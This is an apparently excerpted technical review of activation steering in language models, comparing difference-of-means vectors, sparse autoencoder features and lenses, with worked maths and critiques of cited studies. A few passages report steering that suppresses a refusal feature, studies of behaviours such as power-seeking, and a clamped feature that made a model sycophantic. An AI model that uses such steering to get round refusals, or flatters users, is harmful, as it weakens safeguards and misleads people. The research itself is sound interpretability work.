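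*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how a refusal vector affects a model once it is added. The best difference-of-means vector for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B came from layer 15, where A_lin was zero for all five of Billa's broad families in the base version. Its effect travelled largely through attention, the part of each layer that copies information between tokens. Preventing the vector from changing which earlier tokens the attention heads read reduced steering performance by about 9% on average across three models, while preventing it from changing what they copied from those tokens reduced it by 64%.

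They also passed steering vectors through the copying step of individual heads and read the results with the logit lens. This produced words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even for some vectors that had no intelligible reading of their own, including the difference of means for Llama 3.2 3B. In effect, the later layers had converted the vector into something the output layer could use. A vector can therefore steer well from the middle of the network without being output-aligned there, if the later layers align it.

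Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found a similar pattern with vectors that set a task, such as naming a country's capital. Each vector was the difference in means between prompts with and without worked examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, steering worked even though the logit lens did not show the answer at any layer. Nadaf had expected steering to fail in such cases. In only three combinations did the lens show the answer but steering fail. Steering typically worked best around layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable, if at all, about 20 layers later.

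These cases are weaker evidence against Billa than they first appear. We shouldn't expect a vector for "name the capital" to point at "Paris", because the right answer changes with the prompt. The scoring also favoured steering, which counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a short reply, while the lens had to find the right token immediately. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so a low score at every layer partly means that the unsteered model was not about to answer. Nadaf does show that a steering vector can work without pointing at output words, and that the layers where A_lin is highest may be the wrong ones for steering a task.

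### Allowing for the later layers

Billa's equation could survive in a more general form. The logit lens leaves out everything that the later layers do to a steering vector. To include it, let *J*_ℓ be the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the last layer, which is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes per small change in each number at layer ℓ. Leaving aside the final rescaling, a small push changes the scores by about

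W_U · *J*_ℓ · *αv*

Using the logit lens means assuming that *J*_ℓ changes nothing. This assumption is poor in the middle of the network but reasonable near the output, where little computation remains. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), for example, a vector trained at the second-to-last layer of a mathematics model acted directly on the output scores and through the one remaining feed-forward block, mostly bypassing attention.

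In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a lens of this more general kind, the Jacobian lens, which averages *J*_ℓ over many prompts and token positions. Running it backwards from a word's output vector gives a steering vector for that word. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the original finding that such vectors have strong effects in a continuous band of middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens is most informative between roughly 38 and 92% of the model's depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That range includes many layers where an ordinary logit lens would probably reveal little.

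*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like the Jacobian for any particular prompt, and that each Jacobian describes only small changes, whereas steering often makes large ones. Still, rerunning Billa's 24 families with the Jacobian lens would show whether the correlations reflect alignment with the output itself or only the fact that the logit lens works best where little computation is left.

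### The untested prediction about SAE features

Billa expects SAE features to be most useful for concepts that are present but not output-aligned, and to add less for concepts that are already aligned. Billa leaves testing this prediction to future work. The Golden Gate Bridge is supposed to be an example of a concept that is present but not aligned, but Billa gives no value of A_lin for it and no difference of means to compare with the SAE feature.

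Billa describes concepts with a large probe gap as nonlinearly encoded and suggests that an SAE could extract them. This explanation is doubtful because the linear probe was over 93% accurate at the same layers where A_lin was zero. If that accuracy is real, a single direction already separates the concept there, and "not output-aligned" is a better description than "nonlinear". If unequal class sizes inflated the accuracy, we can't learn much from it about detection and steering either.

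An SAE's nonlinearity affects how far clamping a feature moves the activation, but not the direction it moves in. If a fixed vector works only when the output layer maps it to the right words, the same condition applies to a decoder direction. So when a difference of means fails, an SAE feature of equal strength can succeed only by having a better direction.

A large SAE dictionary may contain a feature whose decoder direction favours the concept's words, and researchers can look for it by scoring features on their effect on the output. The difference of means may also be a poor direction because the examples vary too much in other ways. Both would be good reasons to use an SAE, but neither has anything to do with nonlinear encoding. If a feature steered well from a middle layer without being output-aligned there, that would support Billa's prediction about SAEs but undermine the argument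 for it.

It is also hard to tell which concepts belong in this regime, because a nonlinear probe can learn to compute the answer itself or to output the most common answers. Nadaf checked for this by training a second probe on shuffled labels. For the colours of objects, the real probe's top ten predictions included the right answer for 82 to 88% of prompts, but the shuffled-label probe did at least as well on all six models. Billa describes no such control, and the probe there could predict the next item in most sequences as early as layer 1, which seems suspicious because the model had not yet done much computation.

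A fair test would pick concepts with a high A_mlp under a control of this kind but a low A_lin, and steer them with both difference-of-means vectors and SAE features at the same layer and vector length. If SAE features had no greater advantage on these concepts than on output-aligned ones, Billa's rule for choosing a method would fail, even if A_lin still predicted which concepts a difference of means can steer.

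## The view that averaging must isolate the concept

Even if a model represents a concept as a direction that would work well for steering, a difference of means may miss that direction. Averaging keeps whatever differs between the two sets of texts, which can include topic, length or answer format as well as the concept. On this view, steering mostly fails because researchers have estimated the directions badly, so better examples or a better way of averaging them should solve the problem without a sparse dictionary.

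Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists, and they list several errors that researchers can remove. For example, different prompts for the same concept can pull the average in different directions, and a few unusually long activation differences can dominate it.

### What goes into a mean difference

Let *d* be a vector of length one that points along the concept, and let *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on be the directions of everything else the model represents, such as topic or sentence length. The activation for one text is then

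*h* = *ad* + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ + …

where *a* is how strongly the text expresses the concept and each *b* is how strongly it expresses some other feature. Averaging over *N* texts with the concept and *M* texts without it, and subtracting, gives

*v* = *δd* + *γ*₁*f*₁ + *γ*₂*f*₂ + … + *ε*

Here *δ* is the difference in the average value of *a* between the two kinds of text, and each *γ* is the same difference for another feature. A feature that is equally common in both kinds has a *γ* of zero, however strong it is, and cancels. A feature that tends to occur with the concept does not cancel, and is called a confound. The last term, *ε*, is sampling noise, because a finite set of texts never balances perfectly. Its squared length is on average

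*V*⁺/*N* + *V*⁻/*M*

where *V*⁺ and *V*⁻ are the variances of the activations within each set, summed over all coordinates.

The cosine of the angle between *v* and *d* measures how well averaging has recovered the concept, with 1 for a perfect match. With a single confound, and all three parts at right angles to one another,

cos(*v*, *d*) = *δ* / √(*δ*² + *γ*² + ‖*ε*‖²)

Suppose the concept shifts by 2 between the two kinds of text and a confound shifts by 1. With unlimited texts, the cosine is 2/√5, or about 0.89. If sampling noise adds a squared length of 2, the cosine falls to 2/√7, or about 0.76. Four times as many texts would reduce the noise to a squared length of 0.5 and raise the cosine to about 0.85, but adding more texts would never raise it above 0.89.

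Even at a cosine of 0.89, every unit of push along the concept comes with half a unit along something else. At 0.76, the unwanted push is 0.87 units. This may be harmless at low strengths, but if the concept needs a strong push, the unwanted part can ruin the text before the steering takes effect.

What counts as a confound depends partly on what the experimenter wants. If sad stories often mention funerals, a vector that makes the model mention funerals has a confound for someone who wants a sad tone, but perhaps not for someone who wants sad stories.

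### Adding confounds on purpose

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests the effect of a confound directly. The researchers took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two equal-sized sets of examples. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic group. Each concept's vector was its average activation minus the average over all the concept classes.

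With the skewed examples, the combined AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. But when the experimenters removed the vector's component along the topic direction and changed nothing else, the score rose to 0.583. This is the clearest evidence that a difference of means can fail even when it contains a direction that works.

It also shows that steering can still work when the vector is heavily contaminated. A vector with a cosine of 0.849 with one direction has a cosine of at most 0.53 with any direction at right angles to that one. If the concepts were roughly at right angles to the topic, a badly misdirected vector still scored more than half as high as the original.

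Such an extreme skew shows that a confound can have this effect, but it doesn't show how common confounds are. The results on unaltered examples are more relevant in practice. The paper's method finds a few directions along which the target concept's activations vary a lot and those of other concepts vary little, then keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along them. On AxBench, this scored 75 to 151% higher than a plain difference of means across three models. For Gemma 2 9B, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.84, or to 0.70 when the method's two extra settings were the same for every concept. In a smaller comparison, 23 human raters ranked the methods in the same order as the language model that did the scoring.

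Some of this gain may come from removing sampling noise, since the noise is spread across many dimensions and the method discards most of them. Either way, a much better dense direction existed at the same layer.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted their training examples in three ways and measured how the steering vector changed. They tested six behaviours, such as power-seeking, on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using 800 training pairs per behaviour.

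- When they replaced up to 40% of the pairs with random strings of characters, the vector became shorter but hardly turned.
- When they swapped the labels within pairs, the vector became much shorter, again without turning much. Steering suffered once they had swapped more than about 20% of the pairs, though a higher strength should make up for most of this.
- When they substituted pairs for another behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour, and steering often induced it as well.

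Steering was mostly robust to all three if they affected no more than 10 to 20% of the pairs, probably because that small a share changes the direction of the average vector very little. For example, if a fifth of the pairs come from an unrelated behaviour with an equally long vector, the average is 0.8 of the intended vector plus 0.2 of the unrelated one, which still has a cosine of 0.97 with the intended vector. When Anderson and colleagues rotated the vectors directly, they also found that steering works within a cone of directions around the original.

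A few bad examples are unlikely to explain why a concept resists steering, but a confound that runs through the whole dataset might. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes one in tasks where a model judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. If the two sets of examples are the model's successes and failures, and most failures have the same correct label, the sets also differ in their labels. The resulting vector mostly encodes a preference for one label instead of the better reasoning the researcher wanted. One remedy the paper lists is balancing successes and failures within each label.

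### The signal-to-noise ratio

Researchers do not know the true direction of a real concept, so they cannot compute the cosine above. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a substitute that needs only the examples. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖*v*‖² / (*V*⁺ + *V*⁻)

This is high when the two sets of activations are far apart compared with the spread within each set.

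They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 were about personality and attitudes, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. The six models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each dataset and layer, they computed a difference of means on half the questions and tested it on the rest. They defined a model's preference as the target answer's score minus the other answer's score, before the model turns the scores into probabilities. They measured steerability by how much this preference rose per unit of steering strength.

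The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 across all models, and at between 0.69 and 0.82 within individual models. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. This is a strong relationship for such a simple statistic, and it holds over far more models and datasets than most results on steerability.

However, Bhattarai and Alhanai added each vector at its natural length, so a longer vector can raise both the ratio and the measured steerability without pointing in a better direction. To check how much this matters, they correlated the ratio's numerator and denominator separately with steerability on the personality datasets.

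| Model | Squared length of *v* | Variance within sets | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | −0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.65 |

The steering vector's length alone predicted almost nothing in the Llama models, so it can't be the whole explanation. But dividing by the variance may not remove the effect of length. If activations with a large spread also tend to be long, the ratio roughly measures the vector's size relative to the activation it is added to. A relatively larger vector should change the output more, whether or not its direction is better. Repeating the analysis with every vector scaled to the same fraction of the activation's length would separate the effect of relative size from that of direction.

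### What the synthetic experiment can show

Bhattarai and Alhanai argue that the ratio is high when averaging has recovered the true direction. They tested this explanation on artificial activations they built in superposition, for which they knew the true direction.

Each activation was the sum of a target feature and 20 to 120 background features. The background features came from a dictionary with up to 100 times as many entries as there were dimensions. The target's average value differed between the two sets by 0.2 to 1.8. They generated 400 pairs for each combination of settings, took the difference between the two sets' averages, and measured the cosine between the result and the true direction.

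The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, but its correlation was only −0.33 with the number of active background features and −0.01 with the maximum overlap between features. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as evidence that separation reflects how well the direction is recovered, not the structure of the superposition.

An appendix gives the distributions, and these limit what the experiment can show. The background features have the same distribution in both sets, so every *γ* is zero on average and there are no confounds. Only sampling noise separates the mean difference from the true direction. In that case, writing *V* for *V*⁺ + *V*⁻,

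‖*v*‖² ≈ *δ*² + *V*/*N*

and therefore

cos²(*v*, *d*) ≈ *δ*² / (*δ*² + *V*/*N*) = 1 − 1/(*N* × SNR)

With *N* fixed at 400, a higher ratio always means a higher cosine, apart from chance. The correlation of 0.91 is thus close to an algebraic necessity. (This assumes that the two members of a pair have independent background features. If they shared them, the noise would nearly vanish and recovery would be almost perfect every time.)

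The weak correlation with the number of active features also depends on the chosen settings. More active features mean a larger *V*, which lowers both the ratio and the cosine. But the number of active features varied by a factor of 6 and *δ*² by a factor of 81, so the gap was bound to have the larger effect. The experiment does support the conclusion that overlap between features doesn't spoil a difference of means as long as the background is balanced.

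A confound can raise the ratio while lowering the cosine. In the earlier example with unlimited texts, the squared length of *v* is 4 without the confound and 5 with it. If the variance within each set stays the same, the confound raises the ratio by 25% and lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.89. A confound as large as the concept would double the ratio and lower the cosine to 0.71.

The tests on real models might not reveal a confound in the vector, because the test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions. A confound that helps distinguish the answers to the training questions probably does so for the test questions too, so the contaminated vector will score well. Bhattarai and Alhanai assigned the letters A and B at random, which removes one obvious confound but not others. Linear classifiers have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that they often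 reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

A high signal-to-noise ratio is therefore good evidence that a vector will change the model's answers on similar questions, but much weaker evidence that the vector isolates the concept.

### Why Bas and Novak found no link

Bas and Novak tested a similar idea on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found no relationship between separation and steering success (*r* = −0.045, *p* = 0.756). The two studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict.

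Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the variance within each set. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's results for Llama 3.1 8B, squared length without this division had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, compared with 0.70 for the full ratio. This suggests that a null result for raw separation is not surprising in this model, although the two papers agree less closely than they appear to, because the rank correlation for squared length was 0.49.

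Bas and Novak also used only layer 15, so a behaviour that steers best at another layer could have a large separation and still score badly. They measured success by the average trait score under steering, not by the change steering produced, so a trait that Llama already showed could score well even with a poor vector.

It is also unclear which measure of separation they correlated. They first describe separation as the average difference in activations between positive and negative examples. In the list of analyses, it is the difference in trait expression between the texts used to build the vectors, and later they refer to the vector's Euclidean norm. If they used trait scores, the result isn't evidence about activations.

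Bas and Novak also found that as they added examples, the separation shrank but steering improved. This fits the derivation well, because sampling noise adds to the length of *v*, so a vector from a few examples tends to be both longer and worse. They conclude that a vector's direction matters far more than its length, as one would expect if the main problem is recovering the direction.

### Directional agreement and inputs that steer the wrong way

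A second predictor depends on individual pairs. Many datasets give each question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, so each question has its own activation difference. Directional agreement is the average cosine between these differences and their mean:

agreement = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*v*, *h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how closely the activation differences from individual pairs agreed in direction within each of 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 questions. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects. In the six least steerable datasets, the individual differences were scattered, and some were at right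 angles to the vector.

Even when the average effect was positive, steering often had the opposite effect on individual questions. It made the model less likely to give the target answer on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets and was lower where agreement was higher.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Braun (2025) found that the individual differences were about equally long in all datasets. However, differences that point in scattered directions partly cancel when averaged. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector (an agreement of about 0.5), and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long (an agreement of less than 0.25).

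As a result, a strength of 1 gives a smaller push in the datasets with low agreement, which could explain part of their weaker effect. The smaller push is a poor explanation for the inputs that are steered the wrong way, because lengthening the vector would normally make that effect larger. The direction itself must be unsuitable for these inputs.

Directional agreement, like the signal-to-noise ratio, doesn't distinguish the concept from a confound shared by every pair. Suppose each pair differs by 2 along the concept and also has random variation with a squared length of 12. With many pairs, the random variation averages out, and the agreement is 2/√16, or 0.50. If every pair also differs by 1 along the same confound, the agreement rises to √5/√17, or 0.54, even though the averaged vector is worse because it now includes the confound.

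This matters less when one uses agreement to choose a layer rather than to judge whether a concept is clean. Robertson and colleagues measured how closely the individual differences agreed at the last token of the prompt, then searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. Across three models, this cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no change in the best result itself. It noticeably worsened the result for 8 of the 60 model-concept combinations.

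### A bad estimate or no single direction

Low agreement among the individual differences has two possible explanations. The differences may contain a lot of unrelated variation around one good direction, in which case better averaging should help. Alternatively, the right direction may change from one input to another, in which case any average is a compromise. Braun favours the second explanation and doubts that better training data can solve the problem.

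One argument for this view is that the averages are stable. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs. These figures are slightly too high because the smaller sets were drawn from the larger ones, but sampling noise still seems too small to explain the failures. Sampling noise may matter more in studies with only 50 or 72 examples. But stability rules out only noise, because an average that mixes the concept with something else also becomes stable as pairs are added.

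The other argument comes from changing the prompts. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour. All seven kinds had similar average effects, and all shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29 to 43% of test questions. Datasets that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others, so Braun infers that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour. But all seven kinds used the same underlying questions, so a confound in those questions could affect every vector.

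The same experiment also casts doubt on the idea that there is one true direction to recover. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour were as low as 0.07. If two such vectors were equally good estimates of one direction, with unrelated errors, each would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 with it. Yet the vectors worked about equally well. Several directions may produce the same behaviour, or these vectors may differ mainly because Braun recorded some of them at different points in the prompt.

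Braun also found that trained classifiers could completely separate the two sets of activations, even in less steerable datasets, where the sets overlapped along the difference of means. This is weak evidence that averaging had missed a better direction, because Braun trained and checked the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 numbers. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random.

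The improvements on AxBench show that Braun's pessimism about better estimates does not apply to every concept. But they come from different concepts and a different kind of test, so Braun could still be right about these 36 datasets. Applying the same projection to the least steerable of these datasets would test this more directly.

For now, it seems most plausible that each explanation is right for some concepts. When Robertson and colleagues removed the errors they could identify, the gains were mostly for concepts whose direction was stable between contexts. Concepts with high granularity, whose direction rotates, stayed near the same limit however the vector was built. An SAE feature wouldn't obviously do better on those, because its decoder direction is also fixed.

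## The view that superposition calls for sparse features

Supporters of sparse autoencoders argue that a decoder direction should often be better than a difference of means, at least for narrow concepts. They hold that a model keeps most of its concepts in superposition. Averaging over labelled examples of a narrow concept mixes it with the concepts that usually occur alongside it, while a dictionary trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text may learn each as a separate entry. Templeton and colleagues call dictionary learning the natural approach for anyone who accepts superposition and the linear representation hypothesis.

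### Why a network lets concepts overlap

The standard account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They trained tiny networks on artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each input was a list *x* of *n* features. A feature was absent (zero) with a set probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

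*h* = W*x*

*x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of W is the direction the network uses to represent feature *i*, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared errors, each weighted by the importance of its feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

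*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows why rarity matters. A network has to store two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* means the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means the second is. The network fails only when both are present, because they cancel and it reads both as absent. If each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent has an expected squared error of *p*. At *p* = 1%, sharing the dimension makes the expected error 50 times smaller.

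Importance can be added to this example. If errors on the second feature count *I* times as much as errors on the first, sharing costs *p*²(1 + *I*), dropping the second costs *pI*, and dropping the first costs *p*. The cheapest option is then:

| Importance of the second feature | Best option when both are common | Sharing is best when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Drop the second | 9% |
| 1 | Drop either one | 50% |
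| 10 | Give the second the whole dimension | 9% |

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension over the same range of importance. They found the same three outcomes, with sharp transitions between them.

If language models behave in this way, common and useful concepts get dimensions nearly to themselves, while many rare ones, such as particular bridges, share the rest. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, as expected under superposition. This is weak evidence, because random starting weights can produce such neurons even in a network with room for every feature, as Shi and colleagues point out.

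### How much the overlap disturbs a reading

Suppose that *h* is a sum of feature directions of length one, each multiplied by that feature's strength *a*. Reading feature *i* by projecting *h* onto its direction gives

*a*ᵢ + Σ *a*ⱼ cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ)

where the sum is over all the other active features. This sum is the interference.

The cosine between two random directions in *m* dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√*m*. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is 1/48, or about 0.02. When other features are active at strength 1, their contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number. It is typically √50/48, or about 0.15, for 50 features and about 0.36 for 300.

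An interference of 0.15 is small compared with a feature at strength 1, but a large dictionary contains many inactive features that could be mistaken for active ones. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, about 1 in 3,000 inactive features will exceed a threshold of 0.5, which means more than 300 false positives per token in a dictionary of a million. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes nearly all of them but misses about 1 in 20 of the features that are active at strength 1. This is why the encoder needs a threshold, and why superposition works only if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

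When features greatly outnumber the *m* dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/√*m*, however the directions are arranged. Related concepts also tend to overlap more than random ones. For example, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Steering adds to a direction instead of reading from it, but the same cosines apply. In 2,304 dimensions, a push of 10 times a feature's normal maximum changes the reading of a typical unrelated feature by about 0.2 times that maximum. A push of 100 times changes the reading of nearly every other feature in the model, up or down, by about twice that maximum. This may be one reason very strong clamping produces nonsense.

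However, none of this favours an SAE feature over a difference of means. Any vector of the same length overlaps with unrelated directions to about the same extent, however the researcher found it. Averaging also works well despite overlap as long as the background is balanced, as in Bhattarai and Alhanai's synthetic test. Superposition does explain why a model's neurons, or any other list of only *m* directions, can't include a separate direction for every concept. Showing that labelled averages fail requires a further premise about the examples.

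### Narrow concepts and their companions

The view also assumes that a narrow concept appears with the same related concepts across texts. Suppose that 90% of texts about the Golden Gate Bridge also involve San Francisco, compared with 10% of the comparison texts. If all the concept directions are at right angles and equally strong, the difference of means contains 0.8 units of the San Francisco direction for each unit of the bridge direction, and its cosine with the bridge direction is 0.78. Adding four more related concepts, such as fog or tourism, whose frequencies each differ by 40 percentage points between the two sets would lower the cosine to 0.66.

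A broad concept such as sadness appears alongside a wider variety of other concepts. If ten of these, such as funerals and break-ups, are each only 10 percentage points more common in the sad texts, the cosine between the dense direction and the sadness feature's direction is still 0.95. This would explain why dense directions work for some concepts and not for others.

An SAE doesn't depend on one researcher's examples. Its training text includes many passages about San Francisco that have nothing to do with the bridge, and it must rebuild the activations for those too. The features Templeton and colleagues found suggest that it can make fine distinctions. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for:

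- the Golden Gate Bridge itself;
- the word "bridge" in several languages;
- phrases involving "Golden Gate";
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges;
- landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

An average over texts about the bridge would probably contain some of each.

The best evidence that this kind of separation is useful comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from a model's activations, using examples in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read descriptions of the SAE features that the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-handled combination of gender and profession rose from 24% to 76% in Pythia-70M and from 18% to 50% in Gemma 2 2B. Switching off the same number of random features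 didn't help. So the SAE had separated gender from profession, even though the two always went together in the labelled examples. But Marks and colleagues did not compare this with removing a gender direction computed from labels, and removing a cue is easier than steering a model to write about something.

A second experiment suggests that only a small part of a mean difference has much effect on the model's output. Researchers using the Jacobian lens took the average activation for a concept and subtracted the average for a hundred others. A combination of 16 of the lens's word vectors captured only about 6 to 7% of the variance in the result. Yet when they swapped this part for the matching part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they swapped everything else instead, it did so in only 5%. However, the part that had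 the larger effect was a combination of lens vectors, and only a small fraction of SAE decoder directions lined up with vectors of that kind.

There is also a reason to expect an SAE feature's direction to include some concepts that occur with its main one. Suppose the bridge never appears without San Francisco. If the two had separate features, both would have to be active on every text about the bridge. If the bridge feature's decoder direction already includes San Francisco, that feature alone reconstructs the activation just as well, with a lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues derived this effect, called absorption, for a simple case and found an example in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words beginning with "S" did not activate on the word "short", and a feature for that word supplied the information about its first letter.

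A dictionary should therefore be best at separating a concept from companions that are sometimes absent. A researcher could also separate these by choosing better examples, such as comparison texts about other sights in San Francisco, but would have to know which companions to balance. The SAE needs only enough text in which one appears without the other.

### The clamping demonstrations

Supporters of sparse features often cite demonstrations by Templeton and colleagues. When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* introduced a steered version that the public could talk to.

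Other features had subtler effects:

- Clamping a feature for errors in code to 3 times its maximum made the model predict an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug.
- With a feature for addition at 5 times its maximum, the model read a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as adding them, and answered 3.
- With a feature for sycophantic praise at 5 times its maximum, the model congratulated a user for inventing the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

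Templeton and colleagues named these features from the texts on which they were active, then tested them on prompts where they were inactive. The effects matched the names, which is good evidence that the decoder directions represent roughly the concepts they're named for. But several of these concepts are quite broad, so the demonstrations don't show that sparse features have a special advantage for narrow concepts. Shi and colleagues also note that the experimenters tuned the strengths by hand and chose successful examples.

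*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the bridge feature's name, arguing that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that weaker activations also occurred on similar bridges and other tourist attractions, but that the strongest were nearly all on references to the bridge. They argue that strong activations matter most for the model's behaviour. The objection is less serious for steering than for detection, because clamping the feature to a high value hardly depends on the encoder.

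Later results have been mixed. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them when the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. When Cassano and colleagues used SAE features to erase concepts in image generators, 43 to 61% of the resulting images had visible flaws, compared with 1 to 2% without steering. For one method, the share of flawed images fell from 57% to 16% when they used the features only to locate the concept and replaced those parts of the image representation by other means. The features had located the right concept, but steering along them was a poor way to remove it.

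Choosing a feature is also difficult. In a small test from May 2026, a language model had to choose among three to five features with similar descriptions to find the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when also given the later features that each one affected.

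### Steering thousands of features in an image model

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many concepts sparse features can reach in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They set one sparse autoencoder feature at a time to a very high value across the whole image and checked how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Steering reached about 550 concepts (11% of the vocabulary) in a sample of a quarter of the features at one late layer, and about 50 (1%) in a sample of a quarter of the neurons.

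The gain came from the size of the dictionary. A similar share of features and neurons could be steered, typically 10 to 15% in the deeper layers, but the SAE had 49,152 features and the layer had 768 neurons. The SAE had 64 times as many units but reached 11 times as many concepts, so the average feature reached fewer concepts than the average neuron. This supports the claim that a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, but it doesn't show that each sparse direction is unusually good.

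Neurons are also a much weaker baseline than a difference of means. Joseph and colleagues steered the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status, as Elhage and colleagues explain. A neuron there is one of 768 axes, none of them chosen to represent a concept. Since a researcher can compute a difference of means for any word with enough example images, a fairer test would be to compute one for each of the 5,000 words and count how many reach the same threshold.

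Joseph and colleagues also used SAE features to suppress misleading cues, with smaller gains than in the professions experiment. When they suppressed features for blond hair, CLIP's worst-group accuracy at classifying gender in photographs rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. For birds on misleading backgrounds, it rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. Suppressing neurons chosen by the same rule raised worst-group accuracy for gender to 78.9% at most and didn't change it for birds.

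A later study of CLIP shows how similar sparse and dense steering can be. In one method, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, multiply all of an image's active SAE features by the same factor. They prove that this pushes the image's activation *x* away from the average image *b*, apart from the SAE's own rebuilding error *ε*:

*x* + *α*(*x* − *b*) + *αε*

Their second method averages the SAE features of similar images that share the image's label, subtracts the average for similar images with other labels, and decodes the result. Because decoding is linear apart from a constant, this equals the difference between the two groups' mean reconstructed activations. It differs from an ordinary difference of means only because the SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly.

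With correct labels for the similar images, the second method reached 58.8% accuracy on 200 bird species, compared with 56.4% for the "CLIP Steering" baseline. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied classes, it reached 73.3%, below the baseline's 80.4%. An advantage on closely related birds would fit the argument from companions, but the lead there shrank to 0.4 points with a second CLIP encoder. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is picking the features that matter for the task, because the features that matter most for rebuilding an activation are often different.

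### Dictionaries that disagree

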